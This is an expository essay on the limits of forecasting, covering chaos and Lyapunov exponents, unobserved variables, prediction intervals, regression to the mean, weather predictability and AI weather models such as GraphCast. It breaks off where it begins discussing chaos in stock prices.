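# Chaos, unobserved variables and the limits of predicting markets and societies

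## Why some systems can be forecast and others cannot: the basic ideas

Predictability is the degree to which information about a system's present lets a forecaster say what the system will do next. It varies enormously. Astronomers can date an eclipse centuries ahead, while nobody can reliably name next month's best-performing share. Weather, inflation, the popularity of a song and the course of a child's life fall somewhere in between. Where a system falls matters to anyone who pays for forecasts. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) points out that when the best existing method is already close to the upper limit of accuracy, more work on the method will improve it little, even if its accuracy is poor. More work may help a lot if the method is still far from that limit.

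In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classic picture of a perfect forecast. He imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and that could carry out the calculations. He wrote that nothing would be uncertain to such an intellect. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) opens its argument with this passage. Real forecasters measure the present with some error and leave out inputs that matter. In human affairs, they also publish forecasts that people read and act on. These problems affect forecasts in different ways, and simple arithmetic shows how much.

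### Chaos

In a deterministic system, the present state completely fixes the future. Even so, some deterministic systems are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially until forecasts fail. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across this behaviour by accident in a simple weather model.

A much simpler example is the logistic map, a one-line model of an animal population. If x is the population as a share of the maximum its environment can support, the next generation is x' = r·x·(1 − x), where r is a growth rate. With r = 4 and a starting value of 0.3, the next three values are 0.84, 0.5376 and 0.9943. Nothing in the calculation is random. Suppose a forecaster knows the exact rule but measures the starting value with an error of one millionth.

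| Step | True value | Forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.087945 | 0.087926 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.043422 | 0.042968 | 0.00045 |
| 15 | 0.176954 | 0.150514 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 0.941785 | 0.033125 | 0.91 |

The forecast is excellent for ten steps, rough at fifteen and useless at twenty. The gap doubles at each step on average, though it sometimes shrinks, as it does from 0.071 to 0.027 between steps 16 and 17. A millionth doubled twenty times is about one, which is the whole range of x.

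A substitution in *myPhysmatics* (2025) explains the doubling. If x is written as sin²(πθ), the rule doubles θ at each step, and any error in θ doubles with it. In binary notation, doubling a number moves its digits one place to the left, and the whole-number part can then be dropped because it doesn't affect the sine squared. Each step therefore removes one binary digit of the starting value, so a forecaster who knows twenty digits has none left after twenty steps.

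The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average exponential rate at which two nearby states of a system move apart. For this map it equals ln 2, or about 0.69 per step, for almost every starting point, as *On a generalization of the logistic map* notes. Small gaps grow when the exponent is positive and shrink when it is negative, and the same equation can do either, depending on r. Boeing (2016), in *Visual Analysis of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, ran it with r at 2.7 from starting values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and all three paths settled on the same population, so an imprecise measurement of the starting value would not affect the long-run forecast. With r at 3.9, paths starting at 0.5 and 0.50001 looked identical for thirty generations but were very different by the fortieth.

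The exponent λ also sets how long a forecast is useful. If the initial error is ε and the largest tolerable error is η, the forecast stays good for roughly T = (1/λ) × ln(η/ε) steps, a relation that *Learning to Predict Chaos* (2025) applies to machine-learning forecasts. Chaotic systems are hard to predict far ahead because T grows only with the logarithm of the precision of the initial measurement. For the logistic map with an initial error of one millionth and a tolerance of 0.1, T is about 17 steps, and each thousandfold improvement in that precision adds only about ten more.

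AI forecasting models face the same limit. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) tested PANDA, a model already trained on a large collection of chaotic systems, on the equations of a food chain. PANDA predicted several cycles accurately and then diverged from the true path. Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecasting model, had limited accuracy even in the short run. *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that chaotic systems become effectively unpredictable after three to five Lyapunov times. One Lyapunov time is 1/λ, long enough for a gap to grow about 2.7-fold. The limit depends on the size of the initial error relative to the tolerable error. By the formula above, three to five Lyapunov times corresponds to a ratio between roughly 1/20 and 1/150. In the logistic map example, the initial error of one millionth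 takes about fourteen Lyapunov times to fill the whole range.

A forecaster can still predict some properties of a chaotic system. The map's values stay between 0 and 1 and average one half over a long run, whatever the measurement error. The right plot can also reveal the pattern. Boeing plotted a chaotic series beside a random one, and they looked alike. When he plotted each value against the next, the chaotic points fell on a clean curve and the random ones scattered.

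### Missing inputs

An unobserved variable is an input that affects the outcome but is missing from the data or the model. For example, a shop's daily takings might be the sum of two independent and equally variable effects, one from the weather and one from the number of people in a nearby office. The owner records the weather but knows nothing about the office. The owner's best possible forecast uses the weather and assumes the office's effect is average.

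The usual score for such a forecast is R², or variance explained, which is the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecast accounts for. It is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. The variances of independent inputs add up, so the weather supplies exactly half the variance of the takings and R² cannot exceed 0.5. Neither ten more years of records nor a better algorithm would raise that limit.

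An R² of 0.5 also improves a forecast less than it might seem to. If takings follow the normal (bell) curve with a standard deviation of £100, 95% of days fall within £196 of the average, and 95% fall within £139 of the weather model's forecast. The model narrows the range by only 29%, because the width is proportional to the square root of 1 − R². The owner would need an R² of 0.75 to halve the range and 0.99 to cut it to a tenth. An R² of 0.2 narrows it by 11%.

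To an owner who has only the records, the effect of the office looks like pure chance. *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* makes the general point that relevant inputs a learner cannot observe act like noise, as does any part of the true rule that is too complicated for the learner's model to represent. The office manager knows who came in, so would see much less noise in the same takings.

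The term "irreducible error" therefore needs care, because it means the forecast error that remains even with the best possible use of a stated set of inputs. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* offers a concrete test, which is how much outcomes differ among cases that look identical in the data. These differences may come from events after the measurements, or from features that were unmeasured or badly measured. Because the "irreducible" part changes with the inputs, Yan and Rahal separate error that better data or models could remove from randomness that nothing could remove, though researchers dispute whether anyone can know where the boundary is.

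A system that people treat as random can turn out to be predictable, as roulette did. The physicist Doyne Farmer and fellow students reasoned that the ball obeys the laws of motion, and they predicted where it would land using a computer small enough to fit in a shoe. The Thinking Ahead Institute's *Limits to prediction in economics and elsewhere*, a summary of a talk Farmer gave in 2016, records his view that forecasts are limited by chaos and by ignorance, and that ignorance is more likely the limit for markets because they are unlikely to be deterministic systems. When chaos is the limit, better measurement extends the forecast by an amount that can be calculated in advance from the Lyapunov exponent. Overcoming ignorance requires finding the missing variable, and no formula predicts how much work that will take.

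### Two kinds of interval

When an exact forecast is impossible, an honest forecaster gives one of two kinds of range. A confidence interval is a range for an unknown fixed quantity, such as a long-run average, built by a method whose ranges contain that quantity a stated proportion of the time. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a single future outcome with a stated probability. In *Prediction Intervals*, Chatfield (1998) urges forecasters to distinguish the two terms, because some textbooks use "confidence interval" for both.

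An investor might have fifty years of monthly stock returns, 600 in all, with an average of 0.9% and a standard deviation of 4.5%. If the months are independent and follow the bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average extends 1.96 × 4.5 ÷ √600, or about 0.36 percentage points, either side of 0.9%. The 95% prediction interval for next month's return extends 1.96 × 4.5 × √(1 + 1/600), or about 8.8 points, either side. The investor can be fairly sure that the long-run average is between about 0.5% and 1.3%, but can say only that next month's return will probably be between a loss of about 8% and a gain of about 10%.

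Collecting more data narrows the uncertainty about the average return but barely changes the range for next month's return. With 2,400 months of data, the first would halve to 0.18 points and the second would stay at 8.8. The range for the average of several future outcomes falls between the two, and Contini, Spence and Stanley (2024) explain how to calculate it in *Introducing prediction intervals for sample means*. For the average monthly return over the next twelve months, it is about 2.6 points either side.

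People, including experts, often confuse the precision of an average with the spread of individual outcomes. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues report three randomized experiments showing that emphasizing the first over the second can make people seriously misjudge what a result implies. A reader who sees "0.9%, plus or minus 0.36" may well conclude that stocks are predictable.

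Even on its own, a confidence interval is easy to misread. The 95% means that, over many samples, 95% of the intervals calculated this way will contain the true average. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* explains that once the data are in, the theory assigns no probability to the particular interval obtained, which either contains the true value or does not. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found misreadings of this sort in every group that researchers had studied, including people with long experience.

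Anyone can check prediction intervals by counting how often outcomes fall inside them, a rate called coverage. If a forecaster issues two hundred 95% intervals, about 190 outcomes should fall inside. Chatfield reports that in practice fewer do. One reason is fat tails, meaning that extreme outcomes are far more common than under the bell curve. Another is that analysts choose the model that best fits the past and then calculate the interval as if that model were certainly true. In one study Chatfield cites, neural networks fitted to a standard set of airline figures made errors about twice as large on new data (out-of-sample) as on the data used to fit them.

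Chatfield's starkest example is a study by the statistician Draper, who compared ten economic models' forecasts of the oil price in 1990, each made using data up to 1980. The forecasts often disagreed widely, and none of the ten prediction intervals contained the actual price. Analysts normally count only the uncertainty that remains after they choose a model, which Draper estimated was only about a fifth of the total.

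Forecast intervals also need to be wider to cover every outcome in a series than to cover a single outcome. If a firm sets a separate 95% interval for each of the next twelve months and misses are independent, it has a 46% chance of at least one miss, even when every interval is correctly calibrated.

### Regression to the mean

Often the only information about what comes next is the last result. Regression to the mean is the tendency of extreme results to be followed by results nearer the average when the two are imperfectly correlated. It leads to a simple rule:

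forecast = average + correlation × (last result − average)

The forecast equals the last result if the correlation is 1, and the average if it is 0. If a fund beat the average by 10 points and the correlation between one year and the next is 0.3, the rule forecasts that the fund will beat the average by 3 points the next year.

The idea of regression to the mean comes from Francis Galton's study of family heights, *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), which compared 928 adult children with their parents, 205 couples in all. Galton multiplied women's heights by 1.08 to make them comparable with men's, then averaged each couple's heights to get a "mid-parent" height. The population average was 68¼ inches. On average, children's heights differed from it by two-thirds as much as their mid-parent heights did, so a couple with a mid-parent height 4 inches above average could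 expect children about 2⅔ inches above average.

Galton's explanation was biological. He argued that a child inherits partly from remote ancestors, who are average as a group and so pull the child's height back toward the average. But his own table also shows regression from sons to parents. The mid-parents of unusually tall men were only one-third as far from the average as their sons. Ancestry cannot explain why parents should be closer to the average than their children, which suggests a more general cause. Senn (2011) writes in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean* that the point is "not about genetics but about statistics".

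The two fractions differ because mid-parent heights, which are averages of two people, vary less than individual heights. When two quantities vary by different amounts, the multiplier in the rule is the correlation times the ratio of the standard deviations. Galton's fractions imply a correlation of about 0.47, the square root of ⅔ × ⅓. For one parent, whose height varies as much as a child's, the multiplier is the correlation itself, which Galton's *Natural Inheritance* gives as one-third.

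Researchers who overlook the effect see causes that are not there. Senn simulated blood pressure readings for 1,000 people on two occasions, with no treatment in between. The readings averaged about 90, and the correlation between the two occasions was just under 0.8. On the first occasion, 285 people had readings high enough to count as hypertensive. On the second, that group's average was more than 2 points lower. This fits the rule, by which a group averaging about 100 should average about 98 the second time. A doctor who had given only those patients a worthless pill and then measured them again would have concluded that it worked. The population as a whole had not changed, because other people's readings had risen into the high range.

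The cause is selection. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) divides success into skill, meaning stable qualities of whoever succeeds, and luck. Top performers probably had both, and only the skill carries over. The rule allows for this on average, but individual outcomes remain hard to forecast. The R² of such a forecast is the square of the correlation. Galton's correlation of 0.47 gives an R² of 0.22, which narrows the range for a child's height by only 12%.

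### When the system consists of people

Forecasting children's heights does not change them, and one child's height does not depend on what other children choose. In markets and societies, people respond to forecasts, their outcomes depend on what others choose, and their habits change.

Copying amplifies the effects of chance. Suppose two equally good songs have one listener each, and every new listener picks the song of a randomly chosen earlier listener. After thousands of listeners, each song's share of the audience is equally likely to be anything from almost nothing to almost everything. Early luck determines the shares, so no study of the songs could have revealed the winner. Martin and colleagues distinguish forecasts made before the start from forecasts that "peek" at early results, such as a film's opening weekend. Peeking works much better because early success leads to more success,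 but it can't help someone decide which film to make.

People also react to forecasts. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this made economic forecasting impossible, because a published forecast with any authority would change the behaviour it described. *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that a forecast can help cause or prevent what it predicts. Recommending a video can make it popular, while predicting a traffic jam can send drivers elsewhere. Economists after Morgenstern, including Franco Modigliani, showed that he had overstated the problem. Suppose a road will have a 30-minute delay if nobody forecasts one, and each minute of announced delay keeps enough drivers away to cut the real delay by half a minute. A forecast of 30 minutes would reduce the delay to 15, but a forecast of 20 minutes would reduce it to 20 and so be correct. To find that forecast, the forecaster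 has to know how drivers will react.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasters can always find predictions that influence outcomes and still pass strict tests of accuracy, but that such predictions are not always desirable. For example, a warning that a bank will fail can come true because it starts a run that makes the bank fail.

Finally, structural change is a change in the process that produces the data, so that past relationships stop holding. Chatfield gives the oil crisis of 1973 as an example of a sudden shift in many economic variables at once. In the shop example, suppose that office workers tend to stay at home in bad weather, so that the shop's two inputs have a correlation of 0.5. The weather now also helps predict office attendance, and the owner's R² rises from 0.5 to 0.75 with no new measurements. If the firm then requires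 everyone to come in whatever the weather, the correlation falls to zero. The old formula's R² drops to 0.375, below the 0.5 that a refitted formula would give. Its 95% prediction intervals now contain only about 87% of outcomes, so misses rise from one day in twenty to about one in eight.

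## Weather: chaos in a system with known equations

Weather is a good benchmark for the limits of forecasting. Physicists know the equations that govern the air, a forecast does not change the weather it describes, and forecasters find out within days whether they were right. Forecasts have also improved steadily. *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) put the range of useful forecasts from the best global model at about ten days, up from seven days three decades earlier. Five-day track forecasts for Atlantic hurricanes had a smaller average error in 2016 than two-day forecasts had in 1990. Meteorologists disagree about how much further forecasts can improve.

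### Lorenz's rounded numbers

Around 1960 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was simulating a simplified atmosphere with 12 variables to test whether the linear statistical methods of the time could forecast it. *Chaos at Fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013) quotes his account of repeating part of a run. He typed in a line of numbers from an earlier printout and left the computer running. An hour later it had simulated about two months of weather, and the new numbers looked nothing like the old ones. Lorenz suspected a bad vacuum tube. But when he compared the printouts, he saw that the runs had agreed at first, then differed in the last decimal place, then in the one before it. The differences doubled about every four simulated days. The computer calculated with more decimal places than the three it printed, so Lorenz had restarted it from rounded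 values.

Rounding to three decimals causes an error of at most 0.0005, which grows to about 1 after eleven doublings. At four days per doubling, that takes 44 days, which is consistent with Lorenz's recollection that all resemblance disappeared "somewhere in the second month".

Lorenz then looked for the simplest equations that behave this way. *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (Lorenz, 1963) uses three equations that describe a layer of fluid heated from below. The fluid's circulation reverses direction at irregular intervals. When Lorenz plotted each peak of one variable against the next, the points fell on a tent-shaped curve, so each peak determined the next. In an idealized version of that curve, a value M between 0 and 1 becomes 2M if it is below one half and 2 − 2M if it is above. An error of ε in the first peak becomes 2ᵏε after k peaks, the same doubling that ruins forecasts of the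 logistic map.

Lorenz also had an argument that does not depend on any particular equations. Suppose that the weather on two past dates was so alike that no instrument could have detected a difference. A forecaster relying on those instruments would have made the same forecast both times. Since weather does not repeat in cycles, the two sequences must eventually have diverged, so the forecast would have been wrong at least once. Lorenz could not say how far ahead the limit of prediction lay, and thought it could be "a few days or a few centuries". To find out, he suggested running a realistic model twice from nearly identical starts and seeing how long the two runs stay similar. Meteorologists still use these twin experiments.

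### Why a smaller error may not buy much time

If errors double at a constant rate, cutting the initial error tenfold extends the forecast by about 3.3 doubling times, because 2^3.3 is about 10. With a doubling time of two days, each tenfold cut adds about 6.6 days. Each cut is harder to achieve than the last, but under constant doubling there is no fixed limit on how far ahead we can forecast.

Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that the atmosphere is harder to predict than this. It contains motions of every size, from storms thousands of kilometres across to gusts. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* gives the two conditions that together produce a finite prediction horizon in his theory: errors spread from small motions to larger ones, and they double faster in smaller motions.

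To see why, suppose an error needs four days to spread from motions half the size of a large storm to the storm itself. In turbulence of the type Lorenz emphasized, the energy in motions of wavenumber k (the number of waves in a given distance) falls as k to the power −5/3. The time a motion takes to turn over is then proportional to its size to the power ⅔. Each halving of size therefore multiplies the time by 0.63, so the times to add up are 4 days, 2.5 days, 1.6 days and so on.

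If forecasters observe everything down to an eighth of the storm's size, the error climbs three steps in 8.1 days. Observing down to a sixty-fourth gives 10.1 days, and down to one part in 512 gives 10.6. However small the motions they observe, the total never passes 10.8 days. This result depends on how quickly the energy falls. If it fell faster than k to the power −3, small motions would turn over no faster than large ones, so the steps would not shrink and the total would have no upper limit.

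In a 1972 talk, Lorenz asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. People now use "butterfly effect" for any sensitivity to the starting state. Some meteorologists reserve "real butterfly effect" for a stronger claim, which Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, describes as a fixed time horizon for prediction, however small the initial uncertainty. The evidence for this claim comes mainly from simulations and past forecasts. Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, called it an open question whether the exact equations of fluid flow have such a limit. Critics also object that Lorenz's 1969 model used an equation for two-dimensional flow while emphasizing results for the −5/3 spectrum.

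### Where "two weeks" comes from

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the two-week limit, often credited to Lorenz, to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. In an early global model, errors doubled every five days, a rate at which they grow sevenfold in two weeks. The two-week estimate therefore implied that errors in measuring the present weather were about a seventh as large as errors could ever get.

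In their 2019 study, Zhang and colleagues used a far better model, the 9-kilometre one that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs for its daily forecasts. From each of six dates, three in winter and three in summer, they ran ten 20-day forecasts whose starting states differed by about as much as the real uncertainty. They then repeated this with differences one-tenth as large. The first set of forecasts took 10 to 12 days to become as different from one another as they could get, and the second set took 14 to 15 days. Small errors appeared first in areas of rain and spread from there, reaching all of the middle latitudes within three days.

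One of the test periods included a cold spell in northern Europe in January 2016. The 15-day forecast missed it. A second forecast, started from almost exactly the same state, predicted slightly above-normal temperatures in Europe and extreme cold in most of the United States.

A tenfold cut in error therefore bought three to five days. The same study estimates that halving today's error would buy about two days, which suggests a doubling time of about two days. Under simple chaos the tenfold cut should then have bought more than six. The authors fit the growth of error with one equation:

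dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the error as a share of its maximum, α is the growth rate of errors in large weather systems, and β is the rate at which small-scale motions, such as those in thunderstorms, feed in new error. The factor 1 − ε stops the growth at the maximum. If β is zero, the equation describes simple chaos with this limit on error. If β is above zero, errors develop even when the starting state for the large systems is perfect.

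The table shows how much β matters. It uses an α of 0.67 per day and a β one thousandth as large. These values roughly reproduce the study's timings but are not its fitted values. Because ε measures energy, which is proportional to the square of the error, making the initial error ten times smaller lowers the starting ε from 0.01, the value for today's forecasts, to 0.0001.

| Initial error | Days until ε reaches 0.9, if β = 0 | Days until ε reaches 0.9, with β |
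|---|---|---|
| Today's | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| One-tenth of today's | 17.0 | 13.4 |
| One-hundredth | 23.9 | 13.6 |
| None | never | 13.6 |

In the last column, the second tenfold cut adds about three hours. The study's own fit supports the same conclusion, with further improvement adding perhaps hours or minutes.

The limit also depends on the size of the weather feature. In the same experiments, forecasts would lose all skill within three days for features under 200 kilometres across, five days for those under 400, and ten days for those under 1,000.

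These estimates come from comparing runs of the same model, so they assume that errors grow in the model as they do in the atmosphere. A 3-kilometre American model gave similar results, but the researchers could run only one pair of simulations with it. They think errors would probably grow faster in finer models, which would make the true limit slightly shorter than their estimate. The meteorologists Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the method, and the researchers responded in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020). Durran and Gingrich (2014) had already raised a different doubt. In ensembles of forecasts for two winter storms, most of the initial error was in the largest motions, so forecasts may often not be limited by errors that spread up from the smallest motions. If they are right, measuring large weather patterns better would still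 improve forecasts considerably.

### Ensemble forecasting

Forecasters deal with chaos by running many forecasts instead of one. A forecasting centre estimates the current state of the atmosphere by combining observations with a recent short-range forecast, a process called data assimilation. The observations are incomplete and slightly wrong, so many states fit them about equally well. The centre picks a few dozen of these states and runs a weather model forward from each. If 15 of 50 runs produce frost in a town on Thursday morning, the probability of frost is about 30%.

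Forecasters also use the spread of the runs to judge how much to trust them. Depending on the day, the runs may stay close together for a week or scatter within three days. According to Palmer, Döring and Seregin, the real butterfly effect is intermittent in the atmosphere, and forecasters can use an ensemble to predict when it will occur.

The centre then has to check the probabilities. Over many mornings with a 30% forecast of frost, frost should occur on about 30%. The centre can also check how often the real temperature falls within the ensemble's range. In a good ensemble of 39 runs, the real temperature behaves like a fortieth run, equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It should be the lowest or the highest 2 times in 40, so the range from the coldest run to the warmest is a 95% prediction interval. If the real temperature falls outside that range 6 times in 40, the ensemble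 is too narrow. The centre can then make the starting states more varied, add random variation to the model's physics, or widen the results afterwards.

Good coverage alone does not make a forecast useful. A list of the temperatures on the same date in the past 39 years would also have good coverage, apart from the effect of a changing climate, but it would give no information specific to the day being forecast. An ensemble is useful only while its ranges are narrower than the historical ones and still have good coverage. For some phenomena, ensembles remain useful well past two weeks. ECMWF found that its 2013 ensemble could predict the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of cloud and rain that moves slowly around the tropics, about 27 days ahead. The two-week limit applies to the weather at a given moment, and averages over large areas or long periods are easier to forecast.

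### AI weather models

Conventional weather models calculate the motion of the air from the laws of physics, while AI models learn from examples. Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather were trained on about 40 years of ERA5, ECMWF's hour-by-hour reconstruction of past weather. Such a model uses the current state of the atmosphere to predict its state typically 6 to 24 hours later, then uses that prediction as the next input. Models of this type run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than conventional ones, according to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026).

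The success of neural networks at forecasting weather would have surprised Lorenz's generation. Lorenz's argument about two similar dates implied forecasting by finding a close match in past weather, which one researcher estimated in 1994 would need about 10³⁰ years of records. A neural network learns a smooth rule for how the weather changes, so it doesn't need a match for the whole globe. It can apply what it learned from a storm in one region to a similar storm elsewhere.

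The first AI models gave a single forecast that minimized the average error, which made it blurry. If a storm might pass north or south of a city, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is a weak storm spread over both paths. Newer models produce an ensemble by taking random numbers as an extra input, with each draw giving a different possible future. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of doing this. GenCast starts from noise and refines it into a forecast over many passes, which is slower but gives sharp, coherent weather maps. FGN and ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS produce each forecast directly.

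AIFS-CRPS is named after the score used to train it, the continuous ranked probability score. This is the average distance between the runs and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two runs picked at random, where the same run can be picked twice. If the temperature turns out to be 20°C, a single forecast of 22°C scores 2, where lower is better. An ensemble with one run at 18°C and one at 22°C scores 2 − 1 = 1. The score rewards spread only when the forecast is uncertain, because spreading the runs further apart also moves them away from the outcome. Developers often apply the score to each variable and place separately, so an ensemble can have the right odds of strong wind and of heavy rain but the wrong odds of both at once.

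Beucler and colleagues conclude that AI ensembles are well calibrated, and that AI models now rival conventional ones at lead times of up to about a month. Leading forecasting centres are bringing AI models into daily operation. Conventional models are still needed, because AI models learn from reconstructions that depend on conventional models and usually get their starting state from conventional models. AI models can also do worse than conventional ones on record-breaking extremes, which by definition are not in the training data.

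Tiny changes to the starting state grow very fast in the first day or two in conventional weather models, but slowly in most AI models. This difference matters for the two-week limit on forecasts, because either conventional models exaggerate the butterfly effect or AI models fail to reproduce it. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* tested four recent AI models and found that errors spread from small motions to large ones, as they should, but that the models had trouble reproducing the rapid early growth.

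### Thirty days of skill, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim think the atmosphere may be much more predictable than the two-week limit implies. They took 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, and searched for the initial state from which GraphCast would best reproduce the weather that followed each one.

A neural network makes such a search possible because a computer can calculate how a small change to any input would alter the forecast's error. The search began with the ERA5 estimate of the starting state and a two-day forecast. It compared the forecast with the real weather, adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated these steps up to 100 times. Then it lengthened the forecast by three days and went through the process again. A complete search took about four hours on a single processor.

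Ten days ahead, the average error was 86% lower than in ordinary GraphCast forecasts, with individual reductions ranging from 77% to 91%. For 61 of the dates, the researchers extended the search to 32 days. These forecasts were about as good on day 15 as ordinary ones are on day 5. Meteorologists commonly consider a forecast useful while the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal is above 0.6. By that standard, the adjusted forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns were useful for 27.5 days. They were detectably better than the ordinary forecasts for 33 days.

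But the search used the real weather of those 32 days, so all 27.5 days of useful skill fall within the period it was fitting. Such success can be misleading in a chaotic system. For the logistic map, every list of twenty highs and lows has a starting value that reproduces it, even a list made by tossing a coin. Finding that value after the tosses would not make the coin predictable. GraphCast has less freedom than this comparison suggests, since two input states had to match 128 output states in detail. Yet the researchers needed extra numerical precision to go past 14 days, because longer forecasts required ever finer adjustments. In a separate test, small errors in GraphCast doubled about once a day. At that rate, an error would grow about a billionfold in 30 days, and no observing system could measure the atmosphere precisely enough to offset that growth.

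Some of the adjustments may also have corrected GraphCast's own faults rather than errors in the starting state. To test this, the researchers gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather. Its error fell most at four days, by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. This gap probably overstates how much the adjustments compensated for GraphCast's faults, because Pangu-Weather received only part of the correction. It accepts only one of GraphCast's two input states and has no input for vertical motion. On average, the adjustments strengthened the tropical circulation, which other evidence suggests is too weak in ERA5. This is a sign that some of them did correct errors in the starting state.

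A forecaster could get very little of this gain. When Vonich and Hakim added the average adjustment to every starting state, errors over 30 days fell by only 1–2%. The rest of the adjustment was specific to each date, and they had found it using the weather that followed. They say nobody yet knows how to identify these improved starting states in real time.

They interpret the result to mean that errors in large weather patterns come mostly from errors in measuring those patterns, and that small motions affect them only weakly. If so, the slow error growth in AI models may describe the atmosphere correctly rather than being a defect. The experiment is consistent with that view but can't establish it. It shows that there is a path through GraphCast's version of the atmosphere that stays close to the real one for about a month. Forecasting that far ahead would also require telling that path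 from its neighbours on the first day.

### Better forecasts from less data

The butterfly effect may also be missing because the training data leave out the motions that cause it, according to *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026). ERA5 comes from a model with a grid of about 31 kilometres, and many AI models are trained on it only at 6- or 24-hour intervals, so thunderstorms and other small, fast motions are mostly absent.

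Nobody has complete data for the real atmosphere, so the researchers tested the idea on Lorenz 96, a set of equations that Lorenz devised as a simplified model of the atmosphere. It has 8 slow variables, which represent large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones, which change about ten times as quickly. Each slow variable is attached to 32 fast ones. Because the equations are known exactly, the researchers could choose how much of the system to include in a neural network's data. They gave some networks only the slow variables and others all 264. They also set the interval between snapshots to 1, 5 or 10 times the time step used to solve the equations. For each of the six combinations, they trained one network to predict the future and another to predict the past. All twelve networks had the same design and training objective.

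The networks with the least information gave the best forecasts. After the equivalent of 4.5 days, the network given all the variables at the shortest interval had about seven times the forecast error for the slow variables as the network given only the slow variables at the longest interval. But the more accurate forecaster reproduced the system's dynamics less faithfully. Its Lyapunov exponent for the slow variables, which measures how fast small errors grow, was about one-eighth of the true value. The network with complete data came fairly close to the true value, and tiny errors in it grew rapidly, as the butterfly effect requires.

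The networks that predicted the past support the same explanation. Friction and mixing destroy small differences, so running the true equations backwards means recreating them, and the calculation diverges almost at once. Only the networks trained on the reduced data, not those trained on complete data, could run backwards without trouble. For real weather, a model trained on ERA5 predicted 9.1 days into the future and 6.5 days into the past, which suggests it had learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

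This is consistent with the example of the shop's takings, where a missing input set an upper limit on R², because that limit applies to the best possible forecast, which can always ignore an input that does not help. These networks learned to predict one short step and then repeated it, 180 times to reach 4.5 days at the shortest interval and 18 times at the longest, which did not produce the best possible long-range forecast. A network that includes the fast variables has to predict them at every step, and its errors in them soon spread to the slow variables. Leaving the fast variables out avoids those errors, and the network learns their average effect on the slow variables instead. Omitting a variable can therefore improve a forecast if the variable's own state soon becomes unpredictable and its average effect can be worked out from the remaining variables.

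The researchers looked for the same pattern in a real weather model. Pangu-Weather has four networks, trained to predict 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours ahead. Forecasts made entirely with the 24-hour network were useful for 9.3 days, and those made with the 1-hour network for only 2.0 days. Tiny errors grew much faster in the 1-hour network, and their growth resembled the butterfly effect.

This is weaker evidence than the Lorenz 96 experiment, because the four networks differed only in their time step. All of them used the same coarse map, which leaves out the small motions that matter most. The 1-hour network also takes 48 steps to forecast two days ahead, while the 24-hour network takes two, so ordinary errors can accumulate over many more steps. Near the poles, the 1-hour network's forecasts can become physically impossible, and some of the rapid growth there comes from that instability. Hassanzadeh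 and colleagues do not claim to have found the real butterfly effect in this network.

The Lorenz 96 result weakens one argument for a more predictable atmosphere. A network can lack the butterfly effect even when the system it learned from has it, so slow error growth in GraphCast is not evidence of slow error growth in the atmosphere. Two runs of a smooth model may stay close to each other for weeks while both drift away from the real weather. The AI models in this study lost useful skill after about nine days, while ECMWF's conventional model kept it for ten.

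The study also does not prove that the two-week limit is right. Its evidence for rapid error growth comes from conventional models and Lorenz's equations, and it warns that an AI model is not necessarily wrong because it disagrees with a conventional one. Vonich and Hakim suggest testing their adjusted starting states in a conventional model, where small-scale errors do grow quickly. A harder test would be to find better starting states from observations made before the forecast begins, and then predict daily weather beyond two weeks.

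## The search for chaos in stock prices

On 19 October 1987, US share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day. If daily returns followed the bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%, even a 10% fall should not happen in the lifetime of the universe. Large moves also often occur without matching news. *Physics v. Mathematics* (Farmer, 2008) describes a study that compared the biggest US market moves over 40 years with the explanations in the *New York Times* and found that genuine news accounted for a minority of them.

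After the crash, researchers asked whether stock prices follow a chaotic rule, as Lorenz's simulated weather did. Such a rule can produce a series that looks random, including sudden jumps, with no outside cause. Anyone who found the rule could forecast prices a short time ahead. But the researchers had to infer it from prices alone, whereas meteorologists start with the equations.

### How one variable can stand in for the others

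In the shop example, an unobserved variable put a ceiling on R². In a small closed system it need not. The Hénon map, a standard example of chaos, has two variables:

x' = 1 − 1.4x² + y
y' = 0.3x

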